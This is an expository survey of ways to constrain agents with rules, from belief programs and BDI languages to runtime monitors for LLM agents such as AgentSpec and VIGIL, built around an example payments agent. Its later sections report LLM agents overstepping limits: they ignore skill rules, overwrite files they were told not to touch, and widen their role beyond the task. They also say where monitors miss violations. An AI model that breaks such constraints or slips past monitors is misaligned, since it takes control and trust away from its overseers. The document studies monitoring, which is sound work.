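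Even with ranks, evaluating a guard while the program runs is coNP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment. As with knowledge-based programs, the alternative is to compile the program into an ordinary policy, which can be exponentially larger.

### Belief programs

In 2015, Belle and Levesque introduced belief programs, a probabilistic extension of Golog, which is a language for programming agents and robots with actions, tests, choices and loops. In a belief program, any action or sensor can be noisy, and every guard is a condition on the agent's credences.

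*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) illustrates the idea with a robot looking for coffee, which is at position 2 on a line. At first, the robot considers itself equally likely to be at position 0 or 1. It uses its coffee sensor until it is confident enough about where it is, then tries to move one position to the right. Half of these moves leave it where it was. The robot repeats both steps until it is certain that it is at position 2.

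The designer must supply two models, one of how the world works and one of how the robot believes it works. In the example, the sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, but the robot believes the sensor is perfect. Suppose the robot actually starts at position 0, tries to move once and then takes a reading. With probability 0.5 it is at position 1, where there is a 0.1 chance of a false alarm. It therefore has a 0.05 chance of becoming certain that it has found the coffee when it hasn't.

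Unlike knowledge, a belief held with credence 1 can be false. An agent can follow a belief program perfectly and still be consistently wrong if its model of its own evidence is inaccurate.

### The payments agent's thresholds

To turn the payments agent's rule into a belief program, we need to decide how high a credence is high enough. The table of losses determines this. Let p be the agent's credence that the charge is a duplicate. The expected losses are:

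- refund: 100 × (1 − p)
- refuse: 20 × p
- check: 2

Refusing is better than checking if 20p < 2, which means p < 0.10. Refunding is better than checking if 100(1 − p) < 2, which means p > 0.98. Between these values, checking is best. (Refunding and refusing are equally good at p ≈ 0.83, but both then lose about 17, so the agent should do neither.) The program is:

```
case of
  if open ∧ Cr(duplicate) < 0.10 do refuse
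  if open ∧ 0.10 ≤ Cr(duplicate) ≤ 0.98 do check
  if open ∧ Cr(duplicate) > 0.98 do refund
end case
```

The thresholds are highly asymmetrical because the loss from a wrong refund is five times the loss from a wrong refusal, and they would change if the losses changed.

Now suppose that the agent starts with a credence of 0.3 and that free notices from independent sources may arrive before it has to act. Each source reports a duplicate with probability 0.9 if the charge is one and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the credence after the first report of a duplicate is

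(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The effect of further notices is easier to follow in odds, the probability of a duplicate divided by the probability of no duplicate. Each report of a duplicate multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Reports of a duplicate | Odds | Credence | Expected loss from a refund | Expected loss from a refusal | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
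| 0 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 70 | 6 | Check |
| 1 | 3.86 | 0.79 | 20.6 | 15.9 | Check |
| 2 | 34.7 | 0.97 | 2.8 | 19.4 | Check |
| 3 | 312 | 0.997 | 0.3 | 19.9 | Refund |

The agent refunds without opening the ledger only after the third report of a duplicate. If the first source reports no duplicate, the credence falls to about 0.05 and the agent refuses.

An agent that tests for knowledge never makes a wrong refund, but one that uses a credence threshold will make some. If its probabilities are right, about 3 in 1,000 of the refunds it makes at a credence of 0.997 will be wrong.

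The calculation may give the wrong results because it assumes that the sources are independent. If all three notices repeat a single bank record, they provide no more evidence than one. The credence should then be 0.79, and a refund has an expected loss of 20.6 instead of 0.3. Laverny and Lang's traveller faces the same problem if the passers-by have overheard one another. Laverny and Lang solve it by adding hidden variables to the model to represent what the answers have in common, but this helps only if the designer knows about the connection.

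The thresholds also depend on a check settling the question. Suppose there is no ledger and a "check" only buys one more notice, at a cost of 2. At a credence of 0.97, a refund loses 2.80 on average, while buying another notice and then acting as well as possible loses about 2.92. The agent should refund after two reports, even though its credence and the cost of a check are the same as before. A designer needs to know what the agent could still find out before choosing a threshold.

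### Verifying belief programs

Before deploying a belief program, we would want to prove things about it, such as that the agent will probably reach a decision soon. Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-Based Programs and Their Verification*, propose a logic for stating such properties and study when an algorithm can check them. Their 2022 paper pursues the same two aims. There, a property combines a statement about the agent's beliefs, a condition on when it holds and a range of probabilities. Two of the properties they consider for the coffee robot are:

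- P≥0.05[F≤2 B(h = 2: 1)]: with probability at least 0.05, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it is at position 2.
- P=1[F B(h = 2: 1)]: with probability 1, the robot eventually becomes certain that it is at position 2.

Here h is the robot's position, F means "eventually" and F≤2 means "within two steps". For the payments agent, we could similarly require a probability of at least 0.9 that its credence leaves the range from 0.10 to 0.98 within five notices.

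Liu and Lakemeyer consider only belief-conditioned policies, in which the agent makes the same choice whenever its beliefs are the same. If a program leaves some choices open, the property must hold under every such policy.

In the 2022 version, the basic statements in a property can only be about beliefs. "The robot becomes certain that it has found the coffee" is allowed, but "the robot has found the coffee" is not. The robot could therefore become certain with the required probability and still be in the wrong place. This is a serious limitation for a payments company, which cares most about whether the agent refunds charges that aren't duplicates.

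The general verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and property. Liu and Lakemeyer prove this by showing that a belief program can simulate a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves randomly between a finite number of states as it reads letters. The program uses one noisy action for each letter. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton and threshold, whether some sequence of letters takes the automaton to an accepting state with at least the threshold probability. An algorithm that could verify every belief program would decide this too, so no such algorithm can exist.

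Verification is undecidable even though the paper allows each action only finitely many outcomes and lets the agent start with only finitely many possibilities in mind. It is still undecidable if the effects of actions can't depend on the current situation but the probabilities of outcomes can, or vice versa. The paper leaves open the case where neither can, but that case excludes sensing, since a useful sensor must respond to the situation. The paper also studies a special case in which verification is decidable.

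The result rules out a general method, but we can still verify particular programs. With three notices, for example, the payments agent can receive only eight sequences of reports, and we can work out what it does after each.

### Shielding a learning agent

A designer can also use a test of belief to forbid some actions and let the agent learn which of the others to take, which is called shielding. Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning*, tried shielding in a game where the agent crosses a 7 × 7 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two monsters called wumpuses sit on cells that the agent can't see, and it dies if it enters either cell. It notices a smell when it stands next to a wumpus.

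The agent keeps a belief base, a list of what it has observed, such as "no smell here". Its background knowledge includes the number of wumpuses and the fact that every cell next to one smells. The shield allows a move only if the belief base and the background knowledge together imply that the destination has no wumpus. A satisfiability solver can check this. Checking such beliefs is, in general, Θ₂ᴾ-complete, the same class as finding the next action of a knowledge-based program.

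Within these limits, the agent learned by trial and error, using a version of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The situations here were the agent's belief bases, so the learned policy was also belief-conditioned. Engesser and colleagues compared plain learning, learning with a shield, learning with a small bonus for discovering a new smell, and learning with both the shield and the bonus. They ran each version ten times and regularly tested the learned policies on 100 starting positions.

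The shielded agents never ran into a wumpus. They took more steps to reach the goal, but the shield-only agent had the best overall score (the share of games won minus the share in which the agent died). Adding the bonus to the shield made the agent slightly faster but slightly lowered its score. The bonus alone improved on plain learning, but by less than the shield did.

The design guarantees that the agent never dies, since its nose is perfect and its background knowledge is true. The improvement in score is more informative, because the score rose even though the shield stops the agent from taking risks in games it can't win safely. But this is one small game, and the guarantee depends on reliable evidence. If the agent failed to notice a smell, it would record "no smell" and deduce that a neighbouring cell was safe, and the shield would let it walk into a wumpus. A shield that tested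 credences could allow for such errors, but, like the payments agent's threshold for refunds, it would let some fatal moves through.

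## Trigger-goal rules

Trigger-goal rules leave an agent even more freedom than a shield does. They have the form "if you believe X, pursue goal Y", so they specify what the agent should achieve but not how. All the rules for the payments agent so far have named an action. A trigger-goal rule for it would be "If you believe the company charged a customer twice, pursue the goal that the customer is fully compensated."

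"Whole" means the customer has lost no money through the company's mistake. The agent could achieve this with a refund to the customer's card, a bank transfer or, if the customer accepts it, store credit. The rule therefore still works if the card has expired, but its author no longer decides which method the agent uses.

In agent programming, trigger-goal rules appear as goal-adoption rules, triggered goals, and plans that respond to a new belief. Shard theory, an account of what training does to an AI system, describes learned rules with a similar structure.

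### Plan rules in AgentSpeak

AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, is one of many languages for programming agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes the kind of rule these languages share, called a plan. A plan has three parts: an event it responds to, a context condition that must be true, and a body, which is a list of steps.

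In their example, the event is that an agent acquires the goal of getting home. One plan is for when a train is about to leave: walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it and walk home from the other end. A second plan, for when it isn't raining and the agent has a bicycle, is to cycle. The third is to take the bus, and its context condition is always true. The agent runs through the following cycle:

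1. An event occurs, either outside the agent or as a step in one of its own plans.
2. The agent finds the plans that respond to this event.
3. It keeps those whose context conditions are true.
4. It picks one and carries out the body. Each step is an action or a further goal, which starts a new cycle.
5. If a step fails, the agent tries another applicable plan. The goal fails only when no applicable plans are left.

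If the train turns out to be late and it is raining, the agent takes the bus.

A trigger-goal rule is a plan whose event is a new belief and whose body is a goal. Dennis (2017), in *Gwendolen Semantics*, defines a language of this type, in which we could write the payments rule roughly as

`+charged_twice : {B open} ← +!whole`

The first plus sign means that the agent has gained a belief, the braces contain the context condition (the agent believes the complaint is open), and `+!` commits the agent to a goal.

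The rule is triggered only when the agent acquires the belief. If no plan applies at that moment, a Gwendolen agent ignores the event. Suppose the agent learns of the double charge while the complaint is closed, and a colleague reopens the complaint a minute later. The agent still has the belief and the context condition is now true, but the agent does nothing. An auditor who looked only at its current beliefs would expect it to act.

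### Beliefs and goals in GOAL

In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues argue that the "goals" in earlier agent languages are really plans, because they consist of actions to carry out. They call these goals-to-do and contrast them with goals-to-be, which describe a state for the agent to reach. Their language, GOAL, is built around goals-to-be.

A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base. Each goal must be logically consistent, and the agent must not believe that it has already achieved it. Rules have the form φ → do(a), where φ is a condition on the agent's beliefs (B) and goals (G), and a is an action. For example:

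```
B(charged twice)                   → do(adopt(whole))
G(whole) ∧ ¬B(ledger read)         → do(check)
G(whole) ∧ B(ledger shows two)     → do(refund)
```

The first line is a goal-adoption rule, because its action adds a goal to the goal base. The other two are action rules. In an action rule, the belief condition is a precondition for the action, and the goal condition indicates what the action is good for.

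The adoption rule leaves open how the agent pursues the goal, but these two action rules fix that again. A programmer can also write action rules that allow several actions in the same situation, because a rule permits an action when its condition holds but does not require it. GOAL's home page suggests using a learning mechanism, or a planner guided by the rules, to choose among the permitted actions.

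### Keeping and dropping goals

By default, a GOAL agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved that goal. This is called blind commitment. If the refund tool returns success but the bank rejects the payment, the agent drops the goal and the customer gets no refund. If the goal becomes impossible, the agent never drops it.

*Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011) lists five properties that researchers want goals to have. Agents should drop goals only for a good reason, not pursue goals they have already achieved, drop impossible goals, know what their goals are, and not adopt conflicting goals. Blind commitment does not meet the requirement to drop impossible goals. GOAL programmers can write additional rules that drop a goal, but they have to anticipate the circumstances in which it should be dropped.

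An agent can also lose the belief that triggered its goal. Suppose the payments agent adopts the goal "the customer has received a refund", then reads the ledger and finds only one charge. Under blind commitment it keeps the goal, and will refund a charge that was never duplicated unless another rule stops it. If the goal is instead "the customer is whole", the agent drops it after reading the ledger, because a customer who paid once has lost nothing and the agent now believes the goal is achieved.

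Two agents with the same beliefs can act differently because one of them adopted a goal earlier and still has it. To treat trigger-goal rules as a belief-conditioned policy, we have to include the agent's goals in the policy's input, and an auditor needs a record of those goals.

Goals also differ in how long they last. An achievement goal is to reach a state once, while a maintenance goal is to keep a state in place, either by preventing violations or by repairing them. Dastani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a meeting, after which a key participant becomes unavailable. An agent with only an achievement goal has already met it, so it doesn't respond. They propose a combined goal of scheduling the meeting and then keeping the participants available until it takes place.

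The same thing could happen if a bank reverses a refund the next day. Under the Gwendolen rule, the belief in a double charge is no longer new, so it triggers nothing. Under the GOAL rule, the agent can adopt the goal again because it still believes in the double charge and no longer believes that the customer is whole. The GOAL rule therefore works like a maintenance goal that repairs violations, although the goal the agent adopts is an achievement goal.

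### Conflicting goals

Suppose the payments agent has a second rule: "If you believe an account is under investigation for fraud, pursue the goal that the company holds the disputed money." If the agent believes that the company charged a customer twice and that the customer's account is under investigation for fraud, both rules fire.

GOAL allows an agent to hold both goals. De Boer and colleagues require each goal to be consistent on its own, but they don't require the goals to be consistent with one another, because an agent may be able to achieve them at different times. Their example is an agent that wants to be at home and also at the movies. Achieving the goals at different times is a bad solution for the payments agent. It could refund the money and drop the first goal, then take the money back and drop the second. Both triggering beliefs would remain, so it could adopt both goals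 again and repeat this indefinitely.

A Gwendolen agent by default uses a queue to choose which commitment to work on next, and it follows the first applicable plan in its library. The outcome of a conflict may then depend on an order that the programmer never thought of as a priority.

*Cognitive Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, 2006) summarises a different approach, suggested by Michael Bratman, the philosopher whose work inspired the BDI languages. In his account, an agent may have many conflicting desires but cannot weigh them all continually, so it settles on a subset that do not conflict. These become its intentions, and it does not adopt new intentions that conflict with them. This would stop the money from going back and forth, but whichever rule fired first would win, and a company would probably want the fraud rule to win regardless of which fired first. The simplest way to ensure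 this is to add "and you do not believe the account is under investigation" to the refund rule, and to include another rule that drops the refund goal if an investigation begins later.

### One cycle of the payments agent

Suppose the payments agent has three plans for making a customer whole, in this order:

| Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer's card is on file | Refund the charge |
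| B | The ledger is available | Read the ledger, then refund if it shows two charges |
| C | Always true | Issue store credit |

A customer complains, and the agent's credence in a duplicate is 0.3. One of the free notices from the previous section then reports a duplicate, and the cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent's credence rises to 0.79. Its designer counts any credence above 0.5 as belief, so the agent adds "charged twice" to its beliefs.
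2. The new belief triggers the rule, and the agent adopts the goal that the customer is whole.
3. All three plans respond to this goal, and all their context conditions are true.
4. The agent picks the first plan, A, and calls the refund tool.
5. The tool reports success, so the agent believes the customer is whole and drops the goal.

The agent followed its rule without opening the ledger, although checking it is the best action at this credence. If the company charged the customer only once, it loses 100, but the agent still counts the goal as achieved. Winikoff and Cranefield also distinguish success from correctness. In their example, a traffic controller that turns every light at a junction green may achieve its goal, but its behaviour is incorrect.

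One possible remedy is to replace "believe" with "know" in the trigger. The agent would then never refund on a guess, but it would also have no reason to open the ledger, so it would need another rule that gives it the goal of finding out. Dastani and colleagues call this a query goal, which the agent achieves when it believes that something is true or believes that it is false.

### Excluding an unwanted means

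The other remedy is to keep the rule and add a constraint. Dastani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must not book travel until someone has approved the budget, which they write as

(¬bookTravel) U budgetApproved

Here φ U τ, read "φ until τ", means that τ holds now or later, and that φ holds at every moment before then. For the payments agent, we could write (¬refund) U ledgerRead. This excludes plan A unless the agent has already read the ledger.

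This constraint does not exclude plan C. An agent that can't refund the charge can still issue store credit without reading the ledger, which may cost the company just as much. A better constraint is (¬paid) U ledgerRead, where "paid" covers anything of value that the agent gives the customer.

In this logic, "until" requires that the second half of the formula eventually becomes true. If the company charged the customer only once, the agent therefore cannot satisfy "don't pay until you have confirmed a duplicate", although that rule sounds stricter and safer. It can always satisfy "don't pay until you have read the ledger" as long as the ledger is available. If the ledger then shows a single charge, the agent believes that the customer is already whole and drops the goal.

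The constraint requires the agent to check the ledger even after three independent reports of a duplicate, when an immediate refund would be better. An LLM agent may not follow a written constraint, so we would also need software that blocks payments attempted too early.

### Shard theory

An agent might also acquire trigger-goal rules through training, without anyone writing them. According to shard theory, which the AI researcher Alex Turner helped develop, training an agent with rewards strengthens whatever computations led to a reward. In this theory, the agent develops many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in certain situations. A simple shard might be "IF diamond-nearby THEN goto diamond".

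The theory's main example is a baby that has learned to grab any juice it sees in front of it. One day it happens to turn around, sees some juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens the tendency to turn around when the baby thinks there is juice behind it, so the trigger is now a belief rather than something it sees. Later, the baby learns to make movements that it predicts will bring juice into view. When several shards are active, they "bid" for different plans.

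Only the last stage clearly involves a trigger-goal rule, because it is the only stage where the baby chooses a means by predicting its result. "Goto diamond" could be either a fixed routine or a goal. We can't tell which until something blocks the usual route and we see whether the agent finds another.

Critics object that shard theory doesn't explain how simple rules develop into shards that resemble rational agents, with their own beliefs and desires, and negotiate with one another. Researchers already couldn't explain how a collection of rules of thumb becomes a coherent agent, and the critics say shard theory reproduces that problem inside the agent. BDI languages avoid it because a programmer writes the software that selects plans and drops goals. A trained agent has to learn to do this, and the theory needs to explain how.

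Turner replied that the gap is smaller than the critics suggest but still substantial. He said the theory already includes part of the answer. A baby that learns to predict the results of its movements has most of what it needs for simple planning, and training discourages it from turning back and forth between the juice and an adult. He also said that rational agents are not quite the best model for shards, though he was unsure in which respects shards are like agents. His reply gives a reason to expect some coherence, but it does not explain how shards with conflicting aims reach a decision, which Turner agreed was unfinished.

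Some critics also say shard theory only restates a common view among machine-learning researchers, that neural networks are sets of rules of thumb. Turner thinks the common view describes many shallow statistical functions side by side, whereas shard theory describes how rules interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He later reported evidence of several situation-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

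Another objection is that training may produce the wrong trigger. If the people giving rewards make mistakes, a rule that exploits those mistakes earns more reward than the intended one. Turner doubts that networks easily infer the hidden process behind their rewards. A critic answered that networks don't need to, because they can learn simple patterns in the mistakes. In the payments case, if the staff who reward the agent tend to approve refunds for anyone with a receipt, the agent may learn a rule triggered by receipts instead of duplicate charges.

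### Testing agents built from rules

When the rules are written down, we can at least count the behaviors they allow. Winikoff and Cranefield did this by treating an agent's plans as a tree, in which each goal has several plans and each plan has several subgoals. They measured how hard an agent is to test by counting the different paths through the tree, including those on which actions fail.

The smallest case is a goal with two plans, each consisting of one action. If the agent cannot try again after a failure, there are two ways to succeed and two to fail. If it can try again, there are two more ways to succeed, because either plan may work after the other fails. There are still two ways to fail, because the two plans may fail in either order.

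Suppose each plan for a larger goal includes two of these small goals, with one action before, between and after them. With retries, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to complete such a plan and 31 ways to fail. The larger goal can succeed on the first plan in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, or on the second after the first fails in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, for a total of 1,024. The table shows the effect of adding a third level.

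| Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Paths without retries (success / failure) | Paths with retries (success / failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 / 26 | 1,024 / 1,922 |
| 3 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |

Most of the growth comes from retries, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. But retries also make these agents reliable. In a three-level tree with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5% of the time, the main goal fails 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% with them.

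The totals make testing look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the paths involve an unlikely number of failures. In the two-level tree, only 426 of the 2,946 paths include two or fewer failed actions. The trees are also artificially regular. On the other hand, the count doesn't account for the values of variables. If the payments agent's refund tool reports a failure, the agent issues store credit instead. This is correct if the refund really failed, but pays the customer twice if the money went through and only the confirmation was lost. Both cases follow the same path, so testing one doesn't show whether the agent handles the other correctly.

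Instead of testing every path, testers can aim for branch coverage, which means going through every branch of the program at least once. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) calculates that this takes 141 tests for the 62-action tree, which is feasible. An ordinary program of the same size with one exception handler needs at most 122, and the BDI program needed more tests in three of the four sizes compared. However, testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum. It can miss errors that depend on what the agent did earlier, which Winikoff acknowledges is a reason to prefer full path coverage for agents.

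Both measures require a fixed set of plans. If an LLM receives only the goal and works out the steps itself, there is no tree whose paths or branches we can count. We can still check the agent's record of tool calls to see whether it obeyed a constraint such as "don't pay until you have read the ledger", whatever plan it followed.

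## Written rules and belief records in LLM agents

A company that wants its payments agent to read the ledger before it pays can write that rule in the prompt. It can instead give the rule to a runtime monitor, software that checks the agent's actions while the agent runs and can block or change them. Or it can keep an explicit record of the agent's beliefs and make the agent's actions depend on that record.

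| Where the rule is | What decides whether the guard holds | What the guard can refer to | What happens if the agent tries to pay too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model | Anything the author can put into words, including how sure the model is | Nothing stops it |
| Runtime monitor | Ordinary software | Tool calls, their arguments and their results | The monitor blocks or replaces the payment |
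| Belief record | Software or the model, depending on the design | Stored beliefs and how confident each one is | If software reads the record, it can block the payment |

### Rules in the prompt

A prompt can state the rule in the company's own words: refund if you know the charge was duplicated, refuse if you know it was not, and check otherwise. The model has to determine whether it knows either way, and nothing outside the model enforces the rule.

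*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of agents that did not comply with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. One Databricks skill requires the agent to stop immediately if the company's command-line tool is older than version 0.292.0. An agent ran the version check, did not get the required result, and ran the commands anyway. Another agent overwrote an existing file although a Microsoft skill prohibited this. A third saved a spreadsheet in a way that loses its formulas, despite a warning in the Anthropic skill it was using.

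Li and colleagues monitored 216 runs with published skills. Their software raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 of these as violations, equal to 16% of the runs. This shows that agents sometimes break explicit rules, but the 16% doesn't measure how often they disobey them. Some of the violations happened because the instructions were incomplete or contradictory. In a Cloudflare skill, for example, the vendor's sample command broke its own rule about secrets. The software may also have missed some violations.

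The Databricks case suggests one cause. The company's core skill contains the version rule, but the skills that tell the agent to run the commands don't mention it. A payments company might therefore repeat the ledger rule wherever its instructions mention refunds, although Li and colleagues did not test whether repetition helps.

### AgentSpec

A runtime monitor applies the rule itself instead of relying on the model to do so. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules and software that enforces them on agents built with LangChain, a popular agent framework. The software steps in before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes its task.

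Every rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent proposing a money transfer. The check is a list of predicates, which are small functions that return true or false. If all of them return true, the rule counts as violated, and the software runs one or more of four enforcement functions:

- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` pauses the agent and asks the user whether to go ahead.
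- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model that it has violated the rule and asks it for a different action.

In one of their examples, the trigger is a transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. For the payments agent, we could write:

```
rule @ledger_not_read
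trigger refund
check
    !ledger_read
enforce
    invoke_action(read_ledger)
end

rule @single_charge
trigger refund
check
    ledger_read
    !two_charges_on_record
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". If the agent proposes a refund before anyone has read the ledger, the first rule makes it read the ledger instead. If the ledger shows only one charge, the second rule ends the task. Refusals need a similar pair of rules.

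These rules respond only to what the agent proposes. The knowledge-based program for the same policy specifies what the agent should do in every situation, so an agent that apologises to the customer and closes the conversation has violated it. None of the rules above would fire in that case, so we would need another rule that runs when the agent finishes and checks whether the complaint is still open.

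### How well AgentSpec's rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which writes and runs code, 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 types of risk, such as reading sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. But the paper reports that AgentSpec stops over 90% of unsafe code. The rate comes close to that figure if we leave out two types of risk, 58 cases in total, in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. Wang and colleagues also inspected the flagged programs themselves and let another 58 of them through as harmless.

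The second agent controls a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows the robot to pour liquid only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants, prevented 96 hazards. The third test used eight driving scenarios in which a self-driving system had broken traffic laws or failed to finish its journey. With rules adapted from an earlier project, the system passed every run.

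The hand-written rules were based on descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained, so these results mainly show that the language can express the rules people need. They are weaker evidence about risks nobody has described yet. Wang and colleagues also had o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, write rules. For the code agent and the robot, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest. For driving, they gave it no sample cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The robot result is harder to interpret because the paper describes its 95.56% figure both as precision (the share of flagged cases that were really risky) and as the share of risky cases stopped. The second description conflicts with the reported recall of 70.96%, since recall is the share of risky cases stopped. Some of the generated rules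 were also crude. One banned pouring altogether, and another did not stop a kettle full of wine from going on the stove.

Speed is not a problem. Checking the predicates takes one to three milliseconds, while the code agent takes about 25 seconds per task.

### Rules about the whole run

Many policies are about the order of events. Li and colleagues' system, VIGIL, checks such policies against a trace, which is the list of the agent's tool calls so far. Each entry contains an action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited amount of its output. VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so if the trace contains no ledger query, VIGIL assumes that none took place.

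Policies in VIGIL use six temporal forms. The examples here are for the payments agent:

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | This never happens | Never delete a ledger entry |
| Precedence | This happens only after that | Refund only after reading the ledger |
| Response | After this, that must happen later | After a refund, write to the customer |
| Bounded response | After this, that must happen within a set number of events | After a refund, log it within three events |
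| Resolution | The last occurrence of this must meet a requirement by the end of the run | The final draft of a reply must pass a check |
| Until | After this, something is forbidden until that happens | After a fraud alert, pay nothing until a person clears the account |

VIGIL can block an action that breaks an absence or precedence rule. It can check a rule that requires a later action only when the run ends. For example, it can report that the agent never sent the customer a required letter, but it can't prevent the omission by blocking an action.

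The refund policy is a precedence rule:

prec(a ∈ {refund} ∧ charge = x, a ∈ {read_ledger} ∧ charge = x ∧ o ~ "two charges")

Here a is the action, o is the output and ~ means that the text matches. The variable x requires both events to concern the same charge. VIGIL turns the rule into a formula with one condition for each event in the trace:

⋀ₑ [ refund(e) ⇒ ⋁ₑ′ before e ( confirmed(e′) ∧ e′[charge] = e[charge] ) ]

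The formula means that every refund e comes after at least one ledger query e′ that showed two charges and concerned the same charge as e. VIGIL then passes the formula and the facts in the trace to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. It sends one query for each rule in the policy. If the formula and the facts cannot all be true together, the run has broken that rule.

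Suppose a customer complains about charges A and B. The agent reads the ledger for A, finds two charges and refunds A. It then proposes to refund B. The condition for the first refund holds. The condition for the second requires an earlier ledger result for B, and the trace has none, so the formula contradicts the facts. The solver returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction. Here that set contains only the condition for refunding B, so VIGIL blocks that refund. The AgentSpec rules above would allow it if `ledger_read` and `two_charges_on_record` were satisfied by a ledger query for any charge.

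The facts fix every value in the formula, so ordinary code could evaluate it too. In practice, the solver is useful mainly because it identifies the event at fault.

VIGIL uses Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to draft a translation of the company's plain-language policy into the six forms. Other software checks the draft and makes every decision about whether the agent has broken a rule. The process takes an average of 4.4 seconds per run, including 4.1 seconds for the translation.

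In the drafting step, the model may use only terms that it can match to the policy text or the run so far, and it must mark as unsupported any rule it can't connect to the run. The policy language treats an action that never occurred as an empty set, so a refund without any ledger query should count as a violation. But because the run contains no ledger query, the model might mark the ledger rule as unsupported instead. A company should test this case before relying on the system.

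### How well VIGIL worked

Li and colleagues put together 152 runs from two collections of agent tasks and labelled 72 of them as violations. They compared VIGIL with AgentSpec, with Progent, which permits only the tool calls a policy lists, and with Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole trace. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) | F1 |
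|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 92.6% |
| Model as judge | 48 | 5 | 76.8% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 57.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 50.3% |

The choice of runs favoured VIGIL. Li and colleagues looked for policies checkable against a trace and kept a violation only if the trace showed which events were responsible, which excluded violations that VIGIL would have missed. They also gave AgentSpec no memory of earlier events, and approximated any rule that needed it. But the predicates that a language model writes for AgentSpec can take the whole run so far as input, so a programmer could write one that searches for an earlier ledger query. The comparison therefore shows the value of checking earlier events more than it shows a limit of AgentSpec's language. On two other collections, where a single action usually reveals the violation, the systems were much closer (94.2% to 91.9%, and 96.3%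 to 96.0%).

VIGIL also made mistakes. In one run, the policy required an integrity check between creating an archive and deleting the original file, but the agent called a script that did both without the check. VIGIL recorded only the call to the script, so it missed the violation. In another, the policy restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

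### What stands in for the belief

Neither system has a predicate for "the agent believes the charge was duplicated". Their predicates read events, arguments and outputs, so the author has to replace the belief with something observable, such as "a ledger query for this charge has returned two charges".

For a rule about knowledge, the monitor's test loses little compared with the knowledge guard. We assume that the ledger is conclusive, so the two agree as long as the ledger is the only source of knowledge. If the bank begins to send infallible notices, the monitor will block refunds based on them until someone adds a predicate, while the knowledge guard will need no change.

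Replacing a credence is harder. In the belief program's example, the agent's credence passes 0.98 after three reports of a duplicate, so a monitor could count reports and allow a refund after the third. That threshold is correct only if the starting credence is the same and the sources are independent and as accurate as those in the example. If complaints become less reliable, the correct number of reports changes, and the monitor can't detect this from the count.

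The substitute also doesn't show how the model interpreted the evidence. Suppose the ledger shows two charges, but the model misreads it as showing one and issues a refund anyway because the customer is angry. The refund still satisfies every rule above. A clean record from the monitor therefore shows that the evidence was there before the agent paid, but the agent may have paid for another reason.

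### When every step is allowed

An agent can also obey every rule and still do the wrong task. Suppose the company asks the payments agent to resolve one complaint. The agent does so, then checks the customer's other purchases and refunds every duplicate it finds, reading the ledger each time. Its goal has changed from settling a complaint to auditing an account, and rules about the ledger can't prevent that change.

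He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested monitors on failures of this kind. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 248 runs from 80 tasks, which involved using a desktop computer, answering questions about company filings and querying medical records. In 80 runs, the agent did what it was asked. In 81, it started the same way but left the task at a marked step, for example by rewriting its goal, widening its role or relying on evidence it didn't have. In the other 87, it seemed to stay on task but left part of the work undone, relied on weak evidence or carried on after it had finished. The researchers then replayed each run to the monitors one step at a time.

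Their own monitor uses a language model to describe each step in a fixed set of fields, such as how the step relates to the task's goal. A formula combines these descriptions into a score for how far the agent has departed from its role, goal and evidence. With the two larger of the three models they tried, the monitor's F1 for runs that left the task was above 93% in all three areas. It raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of the runs that stayed on task.

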